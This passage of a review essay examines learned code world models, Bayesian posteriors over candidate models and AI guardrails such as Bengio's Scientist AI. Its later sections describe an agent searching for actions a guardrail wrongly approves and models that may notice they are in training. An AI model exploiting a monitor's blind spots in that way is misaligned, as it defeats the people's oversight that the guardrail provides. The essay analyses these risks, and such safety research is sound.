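Lehrach and colleagues say the planner plays about as well with the learned program as with the true code. Their results support this in four of the five games without hidden information. In backgammon, however, the planner with the learned program lost 92 of 100 games going first and 93 going second, even though the program predicted more than 99.9% of new transitions correctly. A rare error in the program's rules could explain the losses, but the cause is not clear.

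The clearest failure was gin rummy, which has several stages of scoring. After 500 calls to the language model, the programs still got about a quarter of new transitions wrong, though the paper's text gives a test accuracy of 79%, slightly higher than its table. The planner using the learned programs beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of their games. That planner forfeited 94% of its games against the planner using the true code, and it came out slightly behind the random player.

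In a game with hidden information, such as a card game, a player cannot see the whole state, so the planner needs plausible guesses about the rest. To supply them, the language model writes a second program, called an inference function, which takes what one player has seen and proposes a complete history of the game, including the deal. The simulator replays that history, and the function passes if the replay produces the same observations. This test checks that the proposed history is possible, but not how probable it is.

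This method still works, though less well, when the log never reveals the hidden cards. The inference functions then explained only 67% of new observations in bargaining and under 10% in gin rummy. The planner still roughly matched or beat Gemini in every game except gin rummy.

### Writing the rules down or predicting each step

Instead of learning a program, one could ask a language model to predict the next state every time. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a small software-team simulation that tracks counts of backlog, technical debt and bugs. The planner's score after twelve steps was the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the debt.

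A small language model wrote a program from the rules, and a planner that looked three steps ahead in that program scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. The planner scored 0.0 when the same language model predicted each next state instead of writing a program. A rule of thumb with no world model scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8.

The language model's score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mixes wrong predictions with badly formatted ones. When the software could not read a reply as a state, it treated the action as having no effect. Schwoebel and colleagues point this out, and say that their conclusion does not depend on how many failures were of each kind. The comparison was also uneven, because computing time limited the language model to two steps of lookahead (it took 86 seconds per episode, against 0.03 for the program). Language models can do much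 better after training on the task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites about 99% accuracy on single steps in structured text environments.

Errors still build up over a longer plan, as they did in the tank's one-hour guarantee. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 82% of 20-step plans are right throughout. A correct program stays correct however long the plan is. In three simulated worlds, Schwoebel and colleagues' programs matched the true rules at every step of all 24 of their 20-step runs, while the language model's predictions had at least one error in every run. People can also read and correct a program's rules, which the safety proposal requires regardless of the scores.

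"Verified" in the paper's title means only that a program runs and keeps certain stated conditions true, such as a count never going negative, on a set of test states. Sometimes a second language model must also find no fault in it. When a very small language model wrote the programs, all of them passed this check, but none had all the rules right.

Accuracy also falls as the number of rules grows. Schwoebel and colleagues had a language model with 7 billion parameters write simulators for invented worlds whose rules interact. Average accuracy was 100% with four rules, 53% with eight, 25% with twelve and 15% with sixteen. Larger language models can surely handle more rules, as the generalized chess result suggests, but a power grid has a great many rules.

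### Many small programs

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the job into hundreds of small programs. In a video game, one program might contain only the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another only the effect of pressing "left" on a platform. Each program *i* gives a probability *pᵢ* to every possible next state, and the system multiplies them together:

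*p*(next state) ∝ ∏ᵢ *pᵢ*(next state)^θᵢ.

The weights θᵢ determine how much each program affects the combined prediction. Suppose one program for the tank predicts from the inflow and gives a rise a probability of 0.8, while another predicts from the drain and gives a rise a probability of 0.4. With both weights at 1, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.73. If the second weight were 0, the combined probability would be 0.8.

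The language model writes new programs from small batches of transitions, an ordinary optimizer fits the programs' weights to the log, and the system deletes programs whose weights are close to zero. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found it much more effective to ask for plain Python and add the randomness afterwards than to ask for programs with probabilities in them, presumably because language models are trained on far more plain Python. This is some evidence for the practical objection to inventing a new modelling language.

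They tested the system on two Atari games after a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game known to be hard for reinforcement learning, it collected the first key and scored 100. WorldCoder with the same planner scored 0, as did a standard reinforcement learning method after 20 million steps. The system also got the key in a rearranged version of the maze without a new demonstration. In *Pong*, it lost by about 12 points on average, while WorldCoder lost by 17. The reinforcement learning method won by 17 after 20 million steps.

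The system learned from lists of the objects on the screen, not from pixels. Software produced these lists, and the researchers had to adapt it by hand for each game. The learned programs can also exceed 4,000 lines in total. Their rules overlap, and weights resolve the conflicts. A person could easily read any one rule, but working out what the rules predict together is harder.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines small weighted "laws", learned from a single episode of goal-free exploration in environments that involve chance.

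Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, went back to a single program for each game. Their language model receives the most informative transitions in condensed form, plus a file that describes the game's objects, controls and layout. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they compared where the program and the real game put the player after eight frames of the planner's chosen action. The positions matched exactly 48.7% of the time, against 0.3% for PoE-World. (They replaced PoE-World's own planner, which had not finished within the time limit.)

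The extra accuracy did not help the planner. It completed five of the game's eight subgoals whether it used the program, PoE-World or a language model's direct predictions. It did no better with perfect previews from the real game, so the planner itself was probably the limit. Dong and colleagues made 56 comparisons between sources of predictions across four games and five planners. Planners did better with the more accurate source in 16 comparisons, equally well in 28 and worse in 12. One reason they give is that their deterministic programs cannot represent an enemy that moves at random, so an action can look safe in the preview and fail in the game.

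### Passing the test and losing the game

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) isolates a more worrying cause. The experiment takes the generalized chess game from the DeepMind study and adds a rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players, but roughly half of those between competent planners, who keep their generals alive longer.

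A program without this rule can score 100% on a log of random games because the rule never came up in them. It is also right about more than 98% of the states the planner examines. But across 2,400 games, a planner with the faulty rules won only 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, while a planner with the true rules won 49.5% against an equal opponent.

That experiment used a hand-written program to isolate the effect of the missing rule. GPT-5.4-mini produced the same failure when it wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test, all on logs where the missing rule never applied, and those nine won 34.5% of their games.

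If a rule applies in a random game with probability *r*, then *N* independent games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. Multiplying by the cost κ of not knowing the rule gives the expected harm:

expected harm = κ(1 − *r*)ᴺ.

For the chess rule and a log of 40 games, the probability of missing it is about 36%.

The same thing can happen with the tank. Suppose the drain valve has a 0.001 chance of jamming shut in any minute, after which the level rises every minute until the tank overflows. The probability that a 1,000-minute log contains no jam is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. From such a log, the loop would produce the four-line program above with a perfect score, and a valid proof would give an overflow probability of 0.68%, within the limit of 1%. With jams included, the true probability is about 1.5%, more than double the proved figure.

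In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language models still left out the missing rule after receiving up to 54 real transitions that showed it at work. In one run, the error messages printed the correct result next to the program's wrong one. In nine of those 12 attempts, the language model fixed everything except that rule, and the other three did worse. Examples constructed from positions that cannot arise in play reduced a larger model's accuracy to 0.4%. When the written description included the rule, the language model coded it correctly the first time.

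Aguilar Martín's conclusion that language models translate rules rather than infer them seems too strong as a general claim. The prompt presented the incomplete rules as the rules of the game, so a language model that relied on them was partly following instructions. In one trial, Claude Sonnet identified the mismatching positions and concluded that its program already matched the specification. PoE-World and Mind-Studio do learn working rules from play. But without the written rules, GPT-5.4 models failed to produce a passing program for the chess variant in any of five attempts, and Lehrach and colleagues' near-perfect programs also began with written rules. This matters for the bitter lesson because much of the content in the best results came from people.

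The remedies mostly concern where to test. Random play rarely reaches the situations that a good planner seeks out, so some of the test games should come from a good planner. Aguilar Martín shows this with Beacon, a small hidden-information game in which random players almost never survive to the final round. An inference function that was wrong only in that round made no errors in 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent planner exposed the error. Searching the game's states, deepest first, also found it, after 17 states, but the number of states to search can grow exponentially in other games.

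In a game, the tester has the true rules and can generate as many expert matches as needed. Nobody has the true rules of a real water system, and engineers may try hardest to avoid the situations that most need testing.

Testing a finished program on fresh data, rather than the log used to build it, also helps. If the program passes on *N* independent samples, then with 95% confidence the chance that a new sample exposes an error is at most ln(20)/*N*, or about 3/*N*. For the tank, 1,000 fresh minutes without a jam would show only that jams happen in at most 0.3% of minutes. At that rate, the overflow probability could be as high as 3.2%. The engineers would need about 8,200 minutes without a jam to support the 1% limit, even if every other part of the model were right.

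Schwoebel and colleagues suggest an easier check that doesn't require knowing the true rules, which is to have a language model write the simulator several times and look for disagreements between the programs. In 900 comparisons on their small worlds, disagreement with the majority identified every error with no false alarms. They warn that this fails if all the programs share a mistake, and programs written from a log without a jam would probably all have the same gap.

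### More search, more data, stronger models

Whether this approach keeps improving with computation depends on what the extra computation pays for. The table collects the measurements from these experiments.

| What increased | What happened | Where it flattened |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model, with written rules (Lehrach and colleagues) | 2 to 17 calls were enough for games without hidden information, and Hand of War took 144 | Gin rummy was still at about 75% after 500 |
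| Size of a search through simple list-processing programs (Schwoebel and colleagues) | Accuracy on new examples rose from 4% to 16% | At 16% |
| Transitions in the log, without written rules (Schwoebel and colleagues) | 43% accuracy | No gain from 100 to 1,000 transitions |
| Recorded games, with one rule missing from the text (Aguilar Martín) | All 120 programs lacked the rule | No gain from 40 to 200 games |
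| Examples in the prompt (Dong and colleagues) | 279 condensed transitions gave 46% accuracy, against 8% for 17 full ones | Not measured |
| Language model, with written rules (Aguilar Martín) | On the chess variant, the smallest model passed in none of 5 attempts and the next size up in 4 | Not measured |
| Language model, without written rules (Schwoebel and colleagues) | 43%, 43% and 33% for models with 7, 20 and 30 billion parameters | No gain |

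Extra repairs help when the language model has a full description and the rules are not too intricate. Branching made little difference in the games without hidden information, where tree search needed about as many calls to the language model as a plain back-and-forth conversation. Dong and colleagues left repairs out of their main experiments because repairing took too long and gave inconsistent gains.

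The flat results come mostly from experiments in which the model had to infer the rules from the log. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 100% on the software-team world when given a written description, but 43% when given only transitions. Schwoebel and colleagues think the log lacked the necessary information because random actions kept producing the same few situations. The 30-billion-parameter model reproduced about 90% of the transitions it saw and did no better on new ones. If two programs agree on every recorded transition, it is impossible to tell from the log which is right, even with a longer search or a better programmer.

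All these language models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and some are small enough to run on a laptop. A stronger model might write the gin rummy rules easily. It might also guess from general knowledge that valves jam. That would be very useful, but the guess would be based on what people have written about valves and would still need to be tested.

Choosing which data to collect helped more than collecting more of it. Schwoebel and colleagues started with 108 candidate rules for the software team and let one program pick the action that would best split the candidates still consistent with the evidence. It found the true rule after 11.2 transitions on average. Random actions took 14.7 and failed to settle two of the five cases. Similarly, an engineer might have two candidate programs for the tank, one in which a jammed valve leads to an overflow and one in which a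 spare drain opens. Years of normal operation might not show her which is right, but she could find out by closing the valve on purpose and watching what happens.

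## Keeping probabilities over many candidate models

An engineer who can't yet test the valve still has to decide whether to run the tank. If several models fit her records, a proof about the best-fitting one doesn't apply to the others, one of which may be true. She can instead keep all the candidates and give each a probability based on the data. Together, these probabilities are called the posterior.

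### Three models of one tank

Suppose engineers are considering three models that differ only in whether the chance of a rise each minute is 1/3, 0.4 or 0.5. From experience with similar tanks, they assign the models initial probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05, known as the prior. They then record 30 minutes over several short runs and see ten rises and twenty falls.

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave to the recorded data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

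P(model | data) = P(model) × P(data | model) / (the sum of the same product over all models).

If the chance of a rise is *p*, the likelihood of this log is *p*¹⁰(1 − *p*)²⁰. The likelihood under the model with *p* = 0.4 is about 0.75 times that under the model with *p* = 1/3, and under the model with *p* = 0.5 it is about 0.18 times.

| Chance of a rise | Prior | Posterior | Overflow probability | Posterior × overflow |
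|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 30% | 0.3% |

The last column adds up to about 1.3%, so the tank fails its 1% specification, even though it would pass under the most likely model. More than half of the risk comes from two models that are probably false.

Averaging the rise chances first would be a mistake. Their average is 0.341, and a single model with that chance gives an overflow probability of 0.86%, which passes. But this tank's rise chance, though unknown, is the same every minute, and most of the overflow risk comes from the possibility that it is high.

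If the engineers recorded 300 minutes with 100 rises, the average risk would fall to 0.71%. More computation would not lower it, because the posterior over three models is already exact. Computation helps when there are too many candidate models to list.

### Sequential Monte Carlo over programs

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates a posterior with a population of weighted samples, called particles. Here each particle is a complete candidate model.

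*Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) applies sequential Monte Carlo to measurements of one quantity over time. The algorithm starts with a grammar that builds descriptions from parts such as a linear trend or a repeating cycle, and a prior probability for each rule of the grammar. It draws a population of descriptions (the particles) from this prior and takes in the data in batches. After each batch, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new data under that particle. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the ones with little weight. It then tries random edits, such as replacing part of a description, and accepts or rejects them by a rule that keeps the posterior as the target distribution.

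As the number of particles grows without limit, averages over them converge to averages over the posterior. In tests on 1,428 monthly economic series, Saad and colleagues improved on the point forecasts of widely used statistical and neural methods by more than 14%. Their algorithm was also 10 to 100 times faster than earlier searches of the same family of models. But these models describe a single variable and ignore outside influences, so they can't predict the effect of closing a valve.

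In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) replaced the grammar with a language model that writes simulators, which can be hundreds of lines long. Their algorithm, ModelSMC, needs observations, a written description of the task and a starting program. In each round it copies some candidate programs and has the language model revise others, then weights each program by the likelihood of the data, averaged over the program's unknown parameters. A program's prior probability is how likely the language model is to write it.

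They prove that the weighted population converges to the posterior, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its size, under four conditions:

- The language model must be able to propose every program that has a nonzero posterior probability.
- The weights must stay below a fixed limit.
- After resampling, the new particles must be independent of one another.
- The likelihoods must be exact.

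The working version doesn't meet the last condition, because a pretrained neural network estimates the likelihoods. The proposals also depend on feedback from earlier rounds, so they don't match the fixed prior in the theorem. Wahl and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept.

They first tested the method without a language model, on 20 candidates, and the true one grew to as much as 80% of the population. They then removed the hormone mechanism from a published kidney model and gave ModelSMC measurements from four diets, taken at five time points each. It recovered a mechanism much like the original, although the original may well have been in the language model's training data. For a model of a nerve cell, they used ten real recordings and ran the method ten times, producing 1,445 particles in all. Nine of the ten runs ranked a slow potassium current as the top addition.

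Keeping a population did not improve the fit. A version with a single particle had the better median score on all three main tasks, though the paper describes the results as comparable. The reason to keep a population is to show which other explanations remain possible, but the runs were small for that purpose. Each nerve-cell run produced about 150 programs. Even 150 independent draws from the exact posterior would miss a model with a weight of 0.01 about 22% of the time. For the tank, missing the 0.5 model would lower the estimated risk from 1.3% to almost exactly the 1% limit.

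### Generative flow networks over causal graphs

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds objects piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) applied the method to causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the tank, a graph might have an arrow from rain to inflow and another from inflow to level. The network starts with a graph that has no arrows, and at each step it either adds one or stops.

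The score of a graph *G* is *R*(*G*) = P(data | *G*) × P(*G*), the top line of Bayes' rule. The network never has to compute the bottom line, which is a sum over every possible graph. Training tries to satisfy this equation for every graph *G* and every graph *G*′ that has one more arrow:

*R*(*G*) × P(*G*′ | *G*) × P(stop | *G*′) = *R*(*G*′) × P_B(*G* | *G*′) × P(stop | *G*).

P(*G*′ | *G*) is the chance that the network adds the arrow that turns *G* into *G*′, and P(stop | *G*) is the chance that it stops at *G*. The fixed term P_B divides the credit among the orders in which the network could have built *G*′. Without it, graphs with many arrows would come up too often because the network can build them in more orders.

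For example, suppose the only candidates are a graph with no arrow, which scores 1, and a graph with an arrow from inflow to level, which scores 3. If the network stops at the empty graph with probability *s*, the equation becomes 1 − *s* = 3*s*, so *s* = 1/4. The network then draws the arrow with probability 3/4, which matches the posterior.

*Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) explains that the network samples from the exact posterior if the equation holds for every step. But a finite training run only brings the two sides of the equation closer together on the graphs it visits. There are 29,281 graphs without loops on five variables, few enough to check the network against the exact posterior, but more than 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten variables.

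The 2022 study found the approximation accurate on small graphs, and *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) reports a close match with the exact probability of each arrow. The 2023 paper also suggests allowing loops. In a controlled tank, the level affects the valve and the valve affects the level, so the graph needs loops unless it has a separate copy of each variable for every minute. A graph does not contain numerical parameters such as the 1/3, but the thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) shows how to include them in the posterior too.

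Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using a trained network to guide the search for particles, then training the network on those particles.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a general AI system, called Scientist AI, around a posterior of this kind. He and his colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A world model would generate causal theories that explain the data, and a neural network called an inference machine would average over those theories to answer questions. The system would have no goals of its own, and people could use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

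Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so the prior favours short theories. The paper argues that good theories can be much smaller than the machinery needed to use them. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. The system could therefore spend most of its computation practising on examples generated from its own theories, much as AlphaGo's successors learned by playing themselves.

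This is a fairly direct answer to the bitter lesson. The paper says that only computation, not data, limits the inference machine's accuracy. This is true of how closely the network can match the posterior, but the posterior itself still depends on the data, as it does for the tank. The paper also notes that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than frontier AI systems.

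Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's most detailed argument so far is Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The paper's predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training data keep claims separate from facts, so a maintenance note saying "the drain is open" becomes a record that a technician wrote this on a certain day, and the system has to infer whether the drain was open. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it.

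The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm when a guardrail screens its answers. Such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that these predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in training directly favours them. The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it measures harm by the posterior instead of by what happens. For example, if the posterior gives almost no weight to a jammed valve, a guardrail that follows the posterior accurately will let the tank overflow. The paper also lists requirements for separating claims from facts, but there is no finished algorithm yet.

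LawZero's published work is still mostly theory and design. Its research page describes experiments in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. These experiments are relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but they do not test Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

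### Letting the most cautious plausible model decide

Averaging predictions across candidate models can hide a prediction of serious harm from one unlikely model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a bound on the risk under the true model, which nobody knows. They assume that one of the candidates is right. If all the candidates are equally credible, the safe course is to use the one that predicts the most harm. If they aren't, the method needs a rule for which candidates to ignore.

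Their rule sorts the models from most to least probable. It keeps a model if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

P(harm | true model) ≤ the largest P(harm | model) among the models kept.

The data points can depend on one another, as they do when an agent chooses its actions based on earlier results. But the true model must be on a countable list with a nonzero prior, and the posterior must be exact.

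Suppose the tank's engineers want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The smallest prior in the table is also 0.05, so α must be below 0.0025, and they choose 0.002. After 30 minutes the rule keeps all three models, and the bound is 30%. After 300 minutes with 100 rises, it still keeps the 0.4 model, and the bound is 4.2%. After 600 minutes with 200 rises, only the 1/3 model remains and the tank passes, though it needed only half as much data to pass when judged by average risk.

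Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data. With enough data, the model with the largest product of posterior and harm gives a safe bound, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough. After 30 minutes, the tank's largest product belongs to the 1/3 model, so this method would already give a bound of 0.68%, far too low if the true chance were 0.4.

The stronger rule becomes very cautious when combined with a prior that favours short descriptions. A true model that takes 40 bits to write, about five characters of ordinary text, has a prior probability of roughly one in a trillion. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below one in 20 trillion, so almost any theory that the data had not made extremely improbable could be enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

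The experiment used a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The agent was not told which of 1,024 candidate models set the payouts, but it could compute the posterior over all of them. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the rejection rule with a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With a large α, it rarely rejected anything and usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as the ordinary average. The experiment tests the rule fairly but avoids the main difficulty of larger systems such as a power grid, which have far too many candidate models to list.

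### When every candidate is wrong

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. Suppose the tank's true chance of a rise is 0.36, which is not on the list. With enough data, the posterior settles on 1/3 because that candidate's predictions are closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. After 5,000 minutes, the data would typically favour 1/3 over 0.4 by thousands to one. The engineers would report an overflow risk of 0.7% with great confidence, while the true risk was about 1.5%.

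They could catch this error by comparing the model with the log directly. Over 5,000 minutes, the level would rise about 36% of the time instead of 33%, a gap of four standard errors. They could then add more candidates or specify only a range for the chance of a rise.

Rare events are harder to handle. If a model with no jams and one with a 0.001 chance of a jam each minute start out equally likely, the second still has a posterior probability of about 27% after the earlier thousand-minute log without a jammed valve. This is an advantage over the repair loop, which would have kept only the simpler program. But a person or a search has to propose the jam model first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests starting with every theory that human scientists have already put forward, so that the system at least doesn't overlook those.

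The engineers can also set aside some probability that all the candidates are wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ does this, where ε is the highest chance of an error in any one step. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per minute, which lowered the tank's bound by about 0.6% over an hour, would lower it by 13% over a day. To keep the reduction to 1% over a day, the engineers would need an ε of about 1 in 143,000, and over a year about 1 in 52 million. Supporting even the one-day figure at 95% confidence would take about ten months of independent test minutes without an error. The bound is correct, but the engineers can't get ε from it or from a posterior over the wrong models.

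### Readable models from an opaque sampler

A GFlowNet is a large neural network that nobody can read, but people can check the models it proposes without trusting the network. If it proposes the 0.4 model for the tank, anyone can read the model, multiply its prior by its likelihood and compare the result with the score of the 1/3 model. A bad sampler can't make a poor model score well, but it can fail to propose a good one, and inspecting the models it did propose won't reveal the omission. The 2025 paper compares the problem to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

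This reply is also weaker for large systems, because calculating the likelihood exactly takes too much computation. The Scientist AI plan may use the inference machine to estimate the likelihoods, and ModelSMC already uses a neural network to do this. People could still read the theories, but not the system that produced their probabilities. The plan lets users ask for increasingly detailed explanations, and it would make the guardrail stricter wherever the estimated error is large.

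Bengio and colleagues list this kind of error among the problems they have not solved. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve may find those whose risk the network underestimates. If that happens, the average error on ordinary questions will be a poor guide to safety, and a more capable agent will be better at finding such actions.

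## Readable models of real systems and their accuracy

A posterior can include only models that a person or program has proposed. Researchers could give a language model the rules of chess, but nobody has a complete set of rules for an epidemic or for how a monkey learns. Models of such systems have to come from data, general knowledge and a lot of search. Large computer systems are easier to model because their code specifies exactly what they do, although the code is far too long for most people to audit. Researchers have tried machine-written models on all of these systems, and in a few cases they have measured how much accuracy the models lose by being readable.

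### Evolving an equation

Evolutionary program search keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one on data, and makes new candidates by changing the better ones. Older systems changed programs at random, for example by swapping pieces of two equations. Newer systems use a language model to rewrite programs, and its changes are more likely to make sense than random ones.

Suppose engineers want a formula for how fast water leaves the tank when the drain is open. They have measured the outflow at many levels *h*. For each candidate formula, a computer fits the constants to most of the measurements, finds the error on the rest, and adds a penalty for length:

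score = error on held-out data (in %) + 0.1 × number of symbols.

The formula *a* × *h* is off by 6% and has three symbols, so it scores 6.3. The language model rewrites it as *a* × √*h*, which is off by 2% and scores 2.4. Another rewrite, a fifth-degree polynomial with 27 symbols, is off by 1.9% but scores 4.6. The search keeps the square-root formula because it has the lowest score. This formula is also the textbook law for a draining tank. Without the penalty for symbols, the search would have chosen the polynomial because its error is 0.1 percentage points lower, but the polynomial would probably be badly wrong at levels outside the measured range.

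A language model may also suggest the square root at once because the textbook was in its training data. That helps the engineers but makes the method hard to test. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs that a small language model was reciting equations from the standard test set of 100 physics equations, because its error dropped abruptly within the first few guesses. They therefore built 239 harder problems. For 111 of them, they solved a known equation for a different variable. For the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones, such as a reaction rate containing *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴). With 1,000 language-model calls per problem, the highest share of correct equations was 31.5% on the rearranged problems and 28.1% on the invented ones.

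Those scores come from language models such as GPT-4o mini, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. A more durable finding is that a close fit doesn't imply the right equation. When GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed chemistry equations without seeing the data, the reported error was about 0.2% of the variance, yet none of the equations had the right form. A wrong equation may be harmless within the range of the data, but a safety proof often has to cover conditions outside that range.

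### Forecasting hospital admissions

Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, searches for whole scientific programs. As Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, explain, a language model rewrites one program at a time, and ERA always picks the program *u* with the highest value of

rank(*u*) + *c* × √*N* / (*T* × (1 + *V*(*u*))).

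Here rank(*u*) runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, *T* is the number of programs so far, *V*(*u*) is the number of programs descended from *u* (counting *u* itself), *N* is the sum of all the *V* values, and *c* is 1. Suppose *T* is 100 and *N* is 400. A program with rank 0.95 and 18 descendants scores 0.96. One with rank 0.90 that the language model has never rewritten scores 1.00, so the model rewrites it next. ERA can therefore return to an old idea when a newer one stops improving.

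The hardest public test was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Dozens of expert teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention weekly forecasts for 52 states and territories. The agency's forecasting hub combines these into an ensemble that has usually been hard to beat. Aygün and colleagues reran the 2024–25 season with ERA, which chose a model for each period by its performance over the previous six weeks. ERA's average error was 26, against 29 for the ensemble, on a score that penalizes both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence. The comparison may favour ERA a little, because ERA used data available in May 2025, which could include corrections the teams did not have when they made their forecasts.

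Much of the content of ERA's strategies still came from people. In a separate three-week test, 14 of the strategies beat the ensemble, and ten of those combined two existing methods. One successful hybrid joined a model of how infections spread to a statistical model of recent trends.

More computation helped, but in most tasks the score levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs. On a flu-forecasting task, a search through 128 programs reached an error of 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best of 1,000 separate attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro only reached 92.4. These errors are on the data that guided the search, so they are probably lower than each method's error on new data.

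ERA maximizes a score that doesn't reward readability. It always produces code, but that code may do no more than build an opaque model, as happened on a forecasting benchmark of 28 datasets. With a free choice of Python libraries, ERA beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard, largely by using ensembles and gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Someone who knows Python can read the code that trains such a model without learning why the model predicts a particular number.

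Aygün and colleagues then limited ERA to basic libraries and a single program for all 28 datasets. That program forecasts a base level and subtracts it, then does the same for the trend, the seasons and the effects of dates such as public holidays, before making a final correction. An auditor could question each step and the list of six countries whose holidays the program includes. Aygün and colleagues call the program "highly competitive", a weaker claim than they make for the unrestricted version. The difference isn't a clean measure of how much accuracy is lost by making a program readable, because the restricted program also had to handle every dataset.

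### Formal models of running software

For software, the code already contains the rules, and the difficulty is deciding what to leave out of the model. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write TLA+ models of eleven real systems. The simplest was a lock of about 200 lines of code, which stops two threads of a program from using the same resource at once. One of the hardest was Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, which use the Raft protocol to agree on each change.

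The benchmark tests whether a TLA+ model compiles, runs, matches logs from the real system, and has the properties the real system should have. The table shows 2025 results for Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote TLA+ models directly from the code, and results for eleven newer language models across all the systems. The newer results come from *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article that much the same team wrote for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers.

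| | Compiles | Runs | Matches the real system | Has the required properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the lock (2025) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on Etcd (2025) | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Eleven newer language models (2026) | nearly 100% for most | 30% to 92% | 46% on average | 41% on average |

The other three language models in the 2025 test could not write an Etcd model that compiled. By 2026, almost every leading language model could do that, but matching the real system remained much harder. The researchers had also changed the matching test to check each recorded step separately, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Gemini 3.1 scored 81% on the required properties, while the weakest language model scored 16%.

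The errors often came from textbooks. When a ZooKeeper server receives a new vote from another server, it overwrites that server's previous vote. Claude Sonnet's model kept both votes, as many published models do. It was not a sound abstraction because it left out the real outcome.

The same model also prevented a server from handling a message from a later election round than its own. A real ZooKeeper server routinely updates its round number and then handles such a message. A proof about this model could be valid and still not cover a large part of the system's normal operation.

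Feedback from the running system can fix many of these errors. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI coding agents write a TLA+ model, run the real software and compare its logs with the model. If the model can't reproduce a logged run, an agent repairs it. A model that allows any behaviour would pass this test, so a model checker also searches the model's possible states for any that break a required property. When it finds one, the agents try to trigger the same failure in the real software. If they can't, they reconsider the model and the property.

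The agents infer the required properties from code, documents and bug reports. For example, they found in MongoDB's revision history that the database can be set to report a change as committed before saving it to disk, so they replaced the textbook property with a weaker one. This makes the model match the software more closely, though a customer might prefer the textbook property.

Using Claude Opus 4.8, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced all of them in the real code. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time the paper came out. SIGOPS reports that Specula also gets full marks on SysMoBench for matching the real systems and for the required properties, although many of the same people built the benchmark and the agent. Some of these researchers had earlier needed months to write such formal models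 by hand.

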